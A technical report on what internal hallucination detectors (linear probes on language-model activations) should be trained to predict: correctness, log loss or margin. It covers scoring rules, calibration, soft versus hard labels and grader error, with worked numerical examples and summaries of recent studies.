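# What an internal hallucination detector should be trained to predict: probability of correctness, log loss or margin

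## How a hallucination detector works and what it can be trained to predict

A hallucination is a language model output that reads plausibly but is false or lacks support in the source it should rest on. Hallucination detectors are programs that estimate how likely such an error is. Some use only the text the model writes, for instance by asking it the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. An internal detector, also called a probe, uses the model's hidden activations, which are the vectors of numbers its layers compute while it processes text. A probe is usually a small predictor, often a linear one, and takes very little computation to run. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the extra computation is under 0.1% of what its language models need to generate a single token (a word or piece of a word).

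An internal detector learns from questions whose correct answers are already known, and its designer has to choose the target, which is the number it learns to predict for each question. The obvious target is whether the model answered correctly. Other options are the log loss, which depends on how much probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the margin, which compares the correct answer with its strongest competitor. These quantities often move together, but they can rank two questions differently by how well the model handled them. This matters because operators use a detector's output to decide when to withhold an answer, pass a question to a stronger model or call in a person.

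### Building a detector

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) is a compact example of the whole procedure. Di Cicco used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight language model with 36 layers, each of which produces a vector of 2,560 numbers at every token. He ran the model on 444 programming tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and recorded the vectors from layers 29 to 36 at the last token of the prompt. The model then wrote its code, and each task's unit tests (short checks that the code gives the required results) determined whether it passed. Each task therefore supplied one vector per recorded layer and one label, pass or fail. About 40% of the first attempts passed.

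Fitting the predictor took three steps. Di Cicco rescaled every dimension to the same mean and spread, compressed the vectors to the directions that hold 95% of their variance, and fitted a logistic regression. A logistic regression takes a weighted sum of its inputs and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

p̂ = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation vector. Training the detector adjusts only w and b and leaves the language model unchanged. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) uses almost the same form for its question-answering baseline, with h taken from one chosen layer at one chosen token.

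Picking the layer that scores best on the test questions would inflate the result, so Di Cicco chose the layer using only the training data, evaluated it once on a held-out fifth of the tasks, and repeated this over 50 random splits. Layer 30 was chosen most often, in 16 of the 50 splits, though its neighbours did nearly as well. Mrykhin and Malykh likewise found that the best layer usually lies between the middle and the end of the network, at a median of layer 25 out of 36 for Qwen3-8B. Bhatnagar and colleagues also got better results from intermediate layers than from the last one. They attribute this to the final layers discarding information about confidence that isn't needed to choose the next token. This is plausible, but better detection at a middle layer does not establish it.

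Di Cicco's detector reached an AUROC of 0.881. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Prompt length alone reached 0.657. When Di Cicco subtracted the linear effect of prompt length from every dimension of the activations, the detector still reached 0.842, so most of the signal came from something else. The experiment covers only one model and 444 tasks, but it shows why a detector's score means little without a simple baseline, because a predictor with 2,560 inputs can easily pick up a superficial feature such as question length.

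A detector learns its grader's mistakes along with everything else, so grading deserves more attention than it usually gets. Unit tests are among the most reliable graders. For trivia questions, Mrykhin and Malykh checked whether the reference answer appeared in the response. Bhatnagar and colleagues distrusted such string matching because a correct answer may use different words, and a chain of reasoning may mention the right answer before reaching a wrong one. They gave GPT-4o the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and asked whether the model's answer was correct. These methods work best when answers are short. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities* (2025) points out that answers of a sentence or two with a single claim can be labeled unambiguously, but people increasingly use language models for long, open-ended text such as medical consultations. All three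 targets require a question with an identifiable correct answer.

### Reading before the answer or after it

A detector can run before the model has generated anything, in which case it usually reads the activations at the last token of the prompt. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives two reasons for reading there. The activations summarise the whole prompt, and at the top of the network a single linear step converts them into the model's scores for the first token of its answer. An early warning lets an operator reroute a question without paying for an unused answer.

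Once the model has answered, a detector can also read activations from the answer. Mrykhin and Malykh used the second-to-last token of the completed sequence. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* reports that using the exact tokens that state the answer detects errors better than earlier techniques. The activations can come from a different model than the one that wrote the text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) describes a detector that feeds a finished response to a separate observer model and averages the observer's activations over the response. The detector's own arithmetic takes under half a millisecond, so nearly all the computation is in running the observer. When Mrykhin and Malykh tested detectors on other models' trivia answers, the detector built on the largest model was typically the best, whichever model had written the answers.

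A detector is generally more accurate when it runs after the model has answered. Bhatnagar and colleagues compared the two reading points on three model families and four question sets, and the detector that included the answer tokens did better in all twelve combinations. For Qwen-2.5-7B on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.873 to 0.940. The gain depends on the task. *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (Miftakhova and Zaytsev, 2026) reports that its best early detectors trailed the best late ones by an average of 4.3% on SQuAD, a set of short-answer questions, and by 6.6% on HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps.

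A detector can also run partway through the model's reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a test that took activations 48 tokens into the reasoning and kept only cases where no answer had yet appeared. Among those 412 cases, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for surface features of the text. The estimate is imprecise because only 45 of the cases ended in a wrong answer. The detector's advantage was also smaller over a fine-tuned language model, which predicted correctness better than the surface features did.

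What "correct" means also depends on when the detector makes its prediction. Once an answer exists, it is right or wrong. Before that, the outcome depends on how the system will choose its tokens. If it takes the most probable token at each step, it produces a single answer, called the greedy answer. If it samples at random from the model's probabilities, it may answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) treats these outcomes as separate things to predict: whether the greedy answer is right, whether the most common of several sampled answers is right, whether at least one of them is right, and what share of them is right. A designer who chooses to predict correctness therefore has to specify which one. In this report, "correctness" from here on means that the greedy answer is right, unless otherwise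 stated.

### The three targets

Multiple-choice questions make the definitions simplest. Let p(a) be the probability that the language model gives to option a, and let c be the correct option. For each question:

- **Correctness:** y = 1 if the option with the highest probability is c, and y = 0 otherwise.
- **Log loss:** L = −ln p(c).
- **Margin:** m = ln p(c) − ln p(r), where r is the wrong option with the highest probability.

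A detector trained to predict correctness outputs the probability that the model's answer is correct. Log loss is 0 when the model gives the correct option a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. At a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. The margin has no upper or lower limit. It is positive when the model ranks the correct option first and negative when it ranks a wrong option first, so, except in ties, the sign of the margin shows whether the model is correct.

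Two invented questions, each with four options, show how the targets come apart.

| | Q1 | Q2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Probabilities of the three rivals | 0.35, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Greedy answer | right | wrong |
| Log loss | 0.916 | 0.799 |
| Margin | +0.134 | −0.105 |

Q2 is better by log loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct option, because that probability is higher in Q2. Q1 is better by correctness and margin because its correct option is the most likely one. The remaining probability in Q1 is spread over three options, whereas in Q2 nearly all of it is on one wrong option, which makes that option more likely than the correct one.

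Each ordering is correct for a different way of choosing answers. With greedy decoding, the user gets the right answer on Q1 and the wrong one on Q2. If the system instead samples from the model's unmodified probabilities, the user gets the right answer 40% of the time on Q1 and 45% of the time on Q2, so the ordering by log loss is correct.

Such reversals can happen only in a middle range of log loss. If the correct option has more than half the probability, it must rank first, so a log loss below 0.693 guarantees a correct greedy answer for any number of options. With four options, a correct option with less than a quarter of the probability cannot rank first, so a log loss above 1.386 guarantees a wrong answer. Between those values, where both Q1 and Q2 fall, the greedy answer can be right or wrong.

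The targets also respond differently to small changes. Suppose the two leading options in Q1 had probabilities of 0.37 and 0.38 instead of 0.40 and 0.35. Correctness would change from 1 to 0, while log loss would rise only from 0.916 to 0.994 and the margin would fall from +0.134 to −0.027. A right-or-wrong label therefore gives opposite values to two nearly identical states of the model, yet doesn't distinguish a wrong answer that barely beat the right one from one that beat it easily. Whether that is a fault depends on what the detector is for. If it checks doses of medicine, for example, a wrong dose is just as wrong when the model nearly chose the right one.

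Longer answers complicate the picture. The log loss of a reference answer that runs to several tokens is still easy to compute: it is the sum of the log losses of the tokens, each given the tokens before it. The margin is harder, because finding the most probable wrong answer would mean searching every string the model might write. A common substitute works one token at a time. *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks* (2026) uses the formula

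m_t = z(reference token) − max z(any other token)

where z is the model's raw score for a token at position t, after the model has received the correct answer up to that point. Raw scores serve as well as log-probabilities here, since the two differ by a constant that is the same for every token and cancels in the subtraction. That work uses the margin to compare two language models on scientific answers, and it trains no detector on it. The token-by-token version also has a weakness where answers have several acceptable wordings: the first token of a correct paraphrase counts as a rival.

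### What the detector can learn without the answer key

All three targets require the answer key. The designer has it during training, but nobody has it at run time, which is why a detector is needed. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities at run time can still see that the leading option in Q2 has 0.50 and the runner-up 0.45, but not that the runner-up is correct.

The detector therefore cannot compute its target for a new question. The best it can do is to give a typical value of the target for questions whose activations look the same. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, define the general problem in these terms. A loss predictor, in their account, takes some features of an input, which may include the internal representations of the model under examination, and returns an estimate of the loss that the model can expect there.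 They fit it by ordinary regression. Applied to the three targets, the detector's output approximates

- P(y = 1 | h), the chance that the greedy answer is right,
- E[L | h], the average log loss, or
- E[m | h], the average margin,

where the bar means "given the activations h".

Suppose a detector cannot tell questions like Q1 from questions like Q2, and the two kinds turn up equally often. Its best forecasts are then 0.5 for correctness, 0.857 for log loss and +0.014 for the margin, none of which is the true value for either kind of question. The sign of a single answer's margin shows whether that answer is right, but the average margin here is positive even though half the answers are wrong, so its sign does not show whether most answers are right. Changing the training target would not give the detector the information it needs to separate the two kinds of question, whereas more informative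 activations would, and its forecasts would then move towards the true values.

### How the training loss shapes the output

The training loss, which is the penalty that the fitting procedure minimises, determines what "a typical value" means. It is chosen separately from the target. Statisticians say that a penalty elicits a summary of the possible outcomes when reporting that summary minimises the expected penalty. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out the two most familiar cases: squared error elicits the mean, and absolute error elicits the median.

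For log loss, the mean and median can be far apart. Suppose a detector cannot tell apart three questions with log losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0. The mean is 1.1 and the median is 0.2. A detector fitted with squared error will forecast 1.1 for all three, while one fitted with absolute error will forecast 0.2. The forecast of 0.2 does not reflect the high loss on the third question, where the model gave the correct answer only a 5% chance.

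Gneiting uses 100,000 simulated forecasts of a volatile asset price to show how badly a mismatch between the forecast and the error measure can mislead. One forecaster knows how the simulation works and always reports the true mean. Another always reports 0.05. Under squared error, the informed forecaster does much better, with an average penalty of 5.07 against 7.61. Under absolute error, the uninformed one does slightly better, with 0.96 against 0.97. This happens because the prices are skewed. They are usually small but occasionally very large, and their median is less than half their mean. Log losses have a similar distribution, with a minimum of zero and no maximum, so anyone who trains a detector to predict average log loss and then compares detectors by absolute error could be misled in the same way.

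With a right-or-wrong target, a detector trained to minimize absolute error would forecast no risk for every group of answers with an error rate below one half. Suppose that 30% of the answers in a group are wrong, and let q be the detector's forecast of error. The expected absolute error is 0.3(1 − q) + 0.7q, or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 0. The expected squared error, 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², is lowest at q = 0.3, the true rate.

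Squared error on outcomes coded 0 or 1 is called the Brier score, and it is a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. In the example, an honest forecast of 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while an overconfident forecast of 10% has a worse score of 0.25. Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score is strictly proper. The zero-one score, which checks only whether the outcome rated most likely occurred, is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives forecasts of 10% and 30% the same score.

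Most detectors of correctness use the logarithmic score as their training loss, where it is called cross-entropy. It is also often called "log loss", which makes it easy to confuse with log loss as a target. The target depends on the probability that the language model gave to the correct answer, whereas the training loss depends on the probability that the detector gave to the outcome "right" or "wrong". Many designers use cross-entropy to train a detector whose target does not involve the language model's log loss.

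A strictly proper loss has its lowest expected value when the detector outputs the true probabilities, but training with one does not guarantee that it will. Gneiting and Raftery's argument for fitting models with such losses applies to large samples and a model family that contains the true distribution. A linear detector trained on a few hundred questions may meet neither condition.

Distinguishing the target from the training loss also helps in interpreting experiments. Miftakhova and Zaytsev keep cross-entropy as the training loss and change the target from a label for the greedy answer to the share of ten sampled answers that are wrong. Lugoloobi and colleagues use squared error when the target is a success rate and cross-entropy when it is a single success or failure. They conclude that the single outcome is more predictable, but they evaluate one kind of detector by rank correlation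 and the other by AUROC. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the target because the loss and the evaluation metric change with it.

Even a strictly proper loss stops eliciting the true probability once the designer adds weights. Wrong answers are often rare, and a common remedy is to make each rare case count for more. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) describes a cross-entropy with such weights, because most of the answers in its training data were correct, and *Grounding Probes* balances its two classes in the same spirit. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong and the designer counts each of them nine times. For an answer with a true error chance of 10%, the best output becomes

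(9 × 0.1) / (9 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5

The detector now outputs a 50% chance of error where the real chance is 10%. The ideal scores keep their order, so they are still useful for ranking. To recover probabilities, the designer has to recalibrate the detector by fitting a mapping from its scores to the error rates observed on held-out questions.

### Calibration, resolution and ranking

A detector is calibrated if its forecasts match observed averages. For example, 10% of the answers to which it gives a 10% chance of error should be wrong. The idea comes from meteorology, and *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. It rained after 7 (23%) of the 31 forecasts of 20% to 29%, so those were about right. It rained after 8 (53%) of the 15 forecasts of 40% to 49%,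 so those were somewhat low. Calibration is a property of a long run of forecasts, not of any single one. It also applies to log loss and margin, in their own units. For example, answers with a forecast log loss of 0.8 should have an average log loss of 0.8.

A detector can be perfectly calibrated but useless. If a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, a detector that predicts a 10% chance of error for every answer is calibrated, but it doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. It lacks resolution, which measures how much the observed error rates of groups of answers with different scores differ from the overall error rate. A detector that splits the same answers into two halves, one with 2% errors and the other with 18%, has some resolution. The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution in a single number.

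AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every forecast ruins the calibration but leaves AUROC unchanged. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing detectors with different targets, because their scores don't need a common unit. Forecasts of probability, log loss and margin (with its sign reversed) can all rank answers by risk. However, AUROC therefore can't show whether a threshold such as "send anything above 20% to a person" will work as intended.

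*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found that the method that ranked answers best was not the best calibrated. It compared six detection methods, which use a model's output rather than its activations, on 600 answers from four small language models. Asking the model to evaluate its own answer gave the best ranking, with an AUROC of 0.688. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers to one question differ in meaning, was the best calibrated, but only after Cherif reversed its scores, which had rated correct answers as riskier than incorrect ones.

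## The case for predicting the probability of a correct answer

Most decisions about a language model's answer depend on whether it is right. If a hospital accepts 1,000 automated answers without review, and each has a 3% chance of being wrong, it can add up the probabilities to estimate that about 30 will be wrong. If it had an average log loss or margin instead, it would first have to convert that into an error rate.

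A probability can also be weighed directly against cost. Lugoloobi and colleagues built a router that chooses among five options: two 7-billion-parameter models and a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, at three levels of reasoning effort. Each option has its own detector, which predicts whether the most common of five sampled answers will be right. For every question the router picks the option with the highest value of

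p̂ − λc

where p̂ is the predicted chance of success, c is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much accuracy the operator will give up to save money. With λ = 0.1, an option with p̂ = 0.85 and c = 0.1 scores 0.84 and beats one with p̂ = 0.90 and c = 1, which scores 0.80. The comparison is fair only if 0.85 means the same thing for every model, so the detectors have to be calibrated. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70% lower cost.

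People can read a probability without training. A nurse can act on "one in five answers like this is wrong", whereas a forecast log loss of 0.8 needs explaining. Anyone who can grade the answers can check the forecasts, even without access to the language model. If a detector gives each of 200 answers a 90% chance of being right, about 180 should be right, though anything from 172 to 188 would be unremarkable. A reviewer who finds only 160 right has good evidence that the detector is overconfident. Checking a forecast of log loss or margin, by contrast, requires the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers.

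Training also needs only grades, which matters most for free text. A model might answer a question about Australia's capital with "Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" or "It's Canberra, not Sydney". All three get the same grade, but the log loss of the reference answer "Canberra" may be high for a model that usually answers in full sentences. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on open-ended trivia questions for six models. About 160 graded questions gave robust results, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540. The detector's score has no fixed unit, so it would need recalibration before anyone could read it as a probability.

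There is a mathematical argument as well. Let Z be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let p\* be the true chance that it is right given the question and the answer, and let c be the detector's forecast. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) splits the expected Brier score into two parts:

E[(c − Z)²] = E[(c − p\*)²] + E[p\*(1 − p\*)]

The first part is zero only if the detector always outputs p\*. Such a detector is also perfectly calibrated, since 70% of the answers with p\* = 0.7 are right by definition. The second part is the remaining uncertainty, which no forecast can reduce without more information. The same algebra applies to a detector whose only input is activations.

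Brier scores are hard to compare across models because they depend on how uncertain the outcomes are as well as on how good the detector is. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), a detector of eventual success scored 0.157 on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 on the larger Qwen3-14B. The detector may have been better on the larger model, or the larger model's results may have been less uncertain. The ideal forecast also depends on the training data. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) states that it is the average outcome under the distribution that supplied those data, and other questions may have different error rates.

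### Training a model to predict whether it knows

In an influential early version of this approach, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022). For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 (using the model's unmodified probabilities) and graded each one. A question with 20 right answers and 10 wrong ones appeared in the training data 30 times, 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know".

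The repeated copies have the same effect as a fraction. If q is the predicted P(IK), the cross-entropy over the 30 copies is

−20 ln q − 10 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 20/30, the observed success rate. Unlike the detectors described so far, this one changed the language model: Kadavath and colleagues fine-tuned all of its weights along with a new output layer.

On held-out trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and reached an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. To compute both figures, Kadavath and colleagues first rounded each question's success rate to 0 or 1. A forecast of 0.6 for a question with a true success rate of 0.6 therefore still receives a penalty of 0.16, so the Brier score does not cleanly measure how well P(IK) matches the success rate.

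P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18%. When a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question, it gave 78%, although its training had included no such articles.

It is less clear that P(IK) measures what a particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues took two models of equal size but different training data, and looked at the questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was only five to seven percentage points higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right. Much of the score may therefore reflect how hard a question is for language models in general. A model can also give a correct answer without knowing that it is correct. For example, a model that picks numbers at random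 will be right about three times in four when asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. This distinction matters to a researcher studying what models know, but not to an operator who only needs right answers.

Kadavath and colleagues also tried signals that require no grades, including the entropy of a model's answers, which is high when the answers vary widely. On programming problems this signal got worse as models grew, because larger models wrote many different programs that all worked. Grades would not train a detector to treat that variety as error, since working programs are all graded correct.

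When trained on trivia alone, P(IK) transferred poorly to LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Its Brier score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training data lowered the score to 0.108.

### Detectors that leave the model unchanged

More recent work mostly trains a small detector on a model's existing activations. Di Cicco's code detector is one of the clearest examples. It ranked tasks far better than prompt length did, and the gap did not narrow when a more flexible baseline, such as a random forest or a small neural network, replaced the simple prompt-length one. The detector's AUROC was 0.881, with a 95% interval of ±0.008, but that interval reflects different splits of the same 444 tasks and is little guide to how the detector would do on a new set.

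The label in that experiment was whether a single attempt passed the tests. In practice, a programmer might let the model try again, and Di Cicco allowed up to four repairs. The model failed 266 tasks at first and repaired only 20 of them. The labels "passes first time" and "passes within five attempts" therefore differ on fewer than 5% of all tasks, so predicting whether the first attempt passes is nearly the same as predicting whether the model can do the task at all. A model that repairs its code well would need separate labels for the two outcomes.

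Di Cicco tested only how well the detector ranks tasks. Other experiments tested the probabilities themselves, often using expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the forecast and the observed success rate when answers are sorted into bins by forecast. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained a logistic detector on 10,000 trivia questions, using activations from after the model had reasoned but before it answered. For Qwen3-14B, the detector's calibration error was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the confidence the model stated in words.

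Results are not always that good. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) trained detectors on one graded answer per forecasting question and used their raw output. The calibration error was between 0.107 and 0.126, depending on the sampling temperature. Probabilities that are off by that much on average are good enough to sort answers roughly, but not to promise a client a 2% error rate. Good signals computed from the model's output can also perform almost as well as a detector. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), a linear detector had the best Brier score after recalibration, at 0.184, but an output-based confidence measure reached 0.187.

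Long answers need a different design, because one answer may contain dozens of facts. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) label individual names, dates, citations and similar details. Claude 4 Sonnet searches the web for each detail and marks it as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify, and the last two count as hallucinated. Each token in a detail gets that detail's label. A linear detector then predicts the probability that each token belongs to a hallucinated detail, and a detail's score is the highest probability among its tokens. The detector runs while the model writes, so it can flag an invented citation as soon as it appears.

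For Llama-3.3-70B on long factual answers, the linear detector had an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version trained together with small additions to the language model's weights reached 0.90. With the threshold set to flag 10% of supported details, the linear detector caught 65% of hallucinated ones and the stronger version caught 72%. Obeso and colleagues consider these detection rates too low for high-stakes use. They measured ranking but not calibration, so a score of 0.7 can't yet be read as a 70% chance of error.

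### Hard and soft labels

Most detectors are trained on hard labels, which mark a single answer, often the greedy one, as right or wrong. These labels can poorly predict how often the model's sampled answers are wrong. A soft label is the share of several sampled answers that are wrong.

Suppose a model's most probable answer to an open question is right but has only 2% of the probability, and the other 98% is spread evenly over a hundred wrong answers. The hard label, which grades only this greedy answer, is "no error", yet 98% of sampled answers would be wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev point out that the reverse can also happen, when the single most probable answer is wrong but nearly all the remaining probability is on different wordings of the right one. The greedy label can therefore differ from the true error rate by almost 1 in either direction. More training questions won't fix this,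 because a detector can predict every greedy label correctly and still be badly wrong about the error rate under sampling.

Sampling removes the bias. Let p be the chance that a sampled answer is wrong. Draw N independent answers, and let Zⱼ be 1 if answer j is wrong and 0 if it is right. The soft label is

s = (Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N) / N

Each Zⱼ has an average value of p, so s does too, which makes it an unbiased estimate. Because Zⱼ is always 0 or 1, its square equals itself, and its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of independent samples add up, and dividing their sum by N divides the variance by N². That gives

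Var(s) = p(1 − p) / N

For p = 0.3, the label's variance is 0.21 with one sample and 0.021 with ten. Its standard deviation, or typical error, falls from 0.46 to 0.14, so ten samples still leave a fair amount of noise. Miftakhova and Zaytsev prove that no other unbiased estimate from the same grades has a lower variance.

The formula also covers N = 1, where one randomly sampled answer gives a hard label that is noisy but unbiased. The greedy label has no sampling noise but may be biased. With cross-entropy as the training loss, the noise from sampling only one answer does not change which forecast is best on average, but it makes that forecast harder to learn from limited data.

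Miftakhova and Zaytsev derive an upper bound on how far a trained detector can fall short of the best one available. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of questions grows, and the other as the total number of graded answers grows. If only 10,000 answers can be graded, the bound is therefore lower for 10,000 questions answered once than for 1,000 questions answered ten times. Sampling several answers per question makes more sense when questions with known answers are scarce. In experiments, the gains from soft labels vary with the task.

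Some designers avoid the choice by dropping the questions on which the labels disagree. For their trivia data, Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers per question and kept only questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. A question that the model gets wrong 30% of the time passes this filter about 17% of the time. The filter gives clean labels but removes most of the questions that the model answers inconsistently, so the AUROC of 0.95 that their linear detector reached on trivia for Llama-3.3-70B probably overstates how well it would do on unfiltered questions.

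### Matching the label to the system

A detector can be trained on soft labels, which give how often the model fails on a question, or on hard labels, which mark a single answer as right or wrong. Which one it should learn depends on how the system answers and when the detector runs.

| How the system answers | When the detector runs | Suitable label |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | Before the answer | Whether the greedy answer is wrong |
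| One random sample | Before the answer | Share of sampled answers that are wrong |
| Majority vote over several samples | Before the answer | Whether the majority answer is wrong |
| Any method | After the answer | Whether that particular answer is wrong |

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times and makes three mistakes. The soft label, which is the fraction of answers that are wrong, would give all ten answers a target risk of 0.3, including the seven right ones. A detector that learned to predict this label perfectly could not pick out the three mistakes, even though it could read the answers.

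A detector can get a high ordinary AUROC just by separating hard questions from easy ones. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* therefore also reports a within-question AUROC, which compares right and wrong answers to the same question. Its detector was well calibrated across questions, but when used to choose among several answers to one question, it did only about as well as taking the most common answer.

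The sampling temperature also matters when the detector makes its prediction before the answer is generated, because a soft label gives the error rate at the temperature used to collect the samples. Miftakhova and Zaytsev sampled at a temperature of 1 and did not test the detector on a model deployed at a different temperature. It is safest to collect the training samples with exactly the same settings the deployed system will use.

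Ease of prediction is a weak reason to choose a label that doesn't match how the system answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that greedy correctness is generally easier to predict than the correctness of a majority vote, but in their three comparisons on mathematics it was easier for one model (an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.76), about the same for another, and much harder for the third (0.68 against 0.85).

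### What grades get wrong and what they leave out

A detector learns its grader's mistakes, so the grader's error rate matters. That rate varies widely. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's grades with human labels on 1,853 short answers and found 95.3% agreement. GPT-5-mini missed fewer than 1% of the errors that people identified, so nearly all the disagreements were acceptable answers that the grader marked wrong. This check did not cover the paper's labels for long answers, which GPT-5-mini produced from memory without a reference answer.

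Longer text is harder to grade. Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia, and their labeling system caught 81% of them. It also flagged 16% of the details they had not changed. In a separate check, a person agreed with the system on 84% of 50 details.

Errors of that size distort probabilities. Suppose a grader marks 80% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones as wrong. In a group where 10% of answers are wrong, it will mark 22.4% as wrong (0.8 × 10% + 0.16 × 90%). In a group where half are wrong, it will mark 48%. A detector that predicts these grades perfectly will put the first group's risk of error at more than twice its true value.

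If the grader is equally unreliable on every kind of question, its errors can be corrected. They don't change the order of the forecasts, and a few hundred careful human grades are enough to estimate the two error rates and adjust for them. But graders tend to fail on particular kinds of answer. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) found that its two automatic graders disagreed mainly on borderline cases, such as paraphrases and answers that the source only partly supported. A detector can learn to treat paraphrases as risky, and recalibrating its scores won't fix that. Grading ten samples instead of one doesn't help either if the grader makes the same mistake each time. Human grades for the borderline cases are a better remedy, though they cost more.

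It may be unclear what "correct" means for a long answer. A two-page summary with one wrong date is neither right nor wrong as a whole. Labeling individual details solves much of this problem, because a detail such as a date can usually be judged right or wrong. It works less well when the error is in how real things are connected, as when a sentence names a real senator and a real treaty but invents the senator's opposition to it. Obeso and colleagues' labeling system often marks the whole phrase in such cases, which catches some of the errors but makes it less clear what is being counted. Miftakhova and Zaytsev accept that their approach does not apply where correctness is subjective or a matter of degree. Switching the target to log loss or margin would not fix this, since both need a reference answer.

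The most serious objection in principle, raised earlier, is that a grade doesn't record how close the model came. Part of the reply is that the detector recovers this information by averaging grades over similar questions. If many questions produce similar activations and near-ties, about half of the greedy answers will be wrong, and the detector will learn to predict about 50%. The other targets also don't measure how much harm an error does. A tenfold overdose and a slightly low dose can have the same log loss and the same margin, because both targets depend on the model's probabilities, not on what the wrong answer would do to a patient.

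The objection is strong here, however, because averaging takes data. A hard label contains at most one bit of information per question. Soft labels contain more, but they are coarse where the model is usually right. Ten samples will include no errors 90% of the time if the true error rate is 1%, and 60% of the time if it is 5%, so two questions with a fivefold difference in risk often get the same label. If each question has only one correct wording, the model's own probabilities distinguish the two without sampling, giving a log loss of 0.010 for the first and 0.051 for the second.

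## The case for predicting log loss

Log loss avoids this coarseness because it takes a different value for every probability the model could give to the correct answer. On four-option questions, it might be 0.01 or 0.6 when the model answers correctly, and 1.5 or 7 when it answers incorrectly.

Log loss also separates confident errors from near misses. A near miss like Q2 has a log loss of 0.8, but if the model gives the correct option a probability of 0.001 and a wrong one nearly all the rest, the log loss is 6.9. Confident errors are harder to catch by other means, because the model's probabilities show no sign of uncertainty.

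Developers also minimise log loss when they pre-train a language model to predict the next token of ordinary text. Activations that help to reduce log loss may well carry information about how large it will be, which makes it worth trying as a target but doesn't show that it works. Log loss is also a mixture of the losses from many possible yes-or-no decisions, so it suits an operator who doesn't yet know how harmful an error will be.

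Log loss labels are easy to produce because there are no answers to generate or grade. The designer appends the reference answer to the question, runs the model once and reads off the probability of each answer token. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (2026) computes log loss this way but averages over the answer's tokens rather than summing. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 to nine of an answer's ten tokens but only 0.01 to the other, a digit needed to get a date right. The sum is 4.6 and the average is 0.46, which is also the average for an answer whose ten tokens each have a probability of 0.63. Averaging can therefore hide a confident error in one decisive token, though summing penalises long answers.

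Few designers of hallucination detectors have trained them to predict log loss. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a study of probes for language models, describes the probes as predicting whether a response is correct or factual. Much of the evidence on loss prediction comes from image models.

### Where loss prediction comes from

*Learning Loss for Active Learning* (Yoo and Kweon, 2019) uses a small module to predict a model's loss on unlabelled images. In active learning, a developer tries to spend less on labelling by choosing which examples to pay people to label, and the images with the highest predicted loss should be the most useful. The module reads activations from several hidden layers and outputs one number, so it closely resembles an internal hallucination detector, except that it trains alongside the main network.

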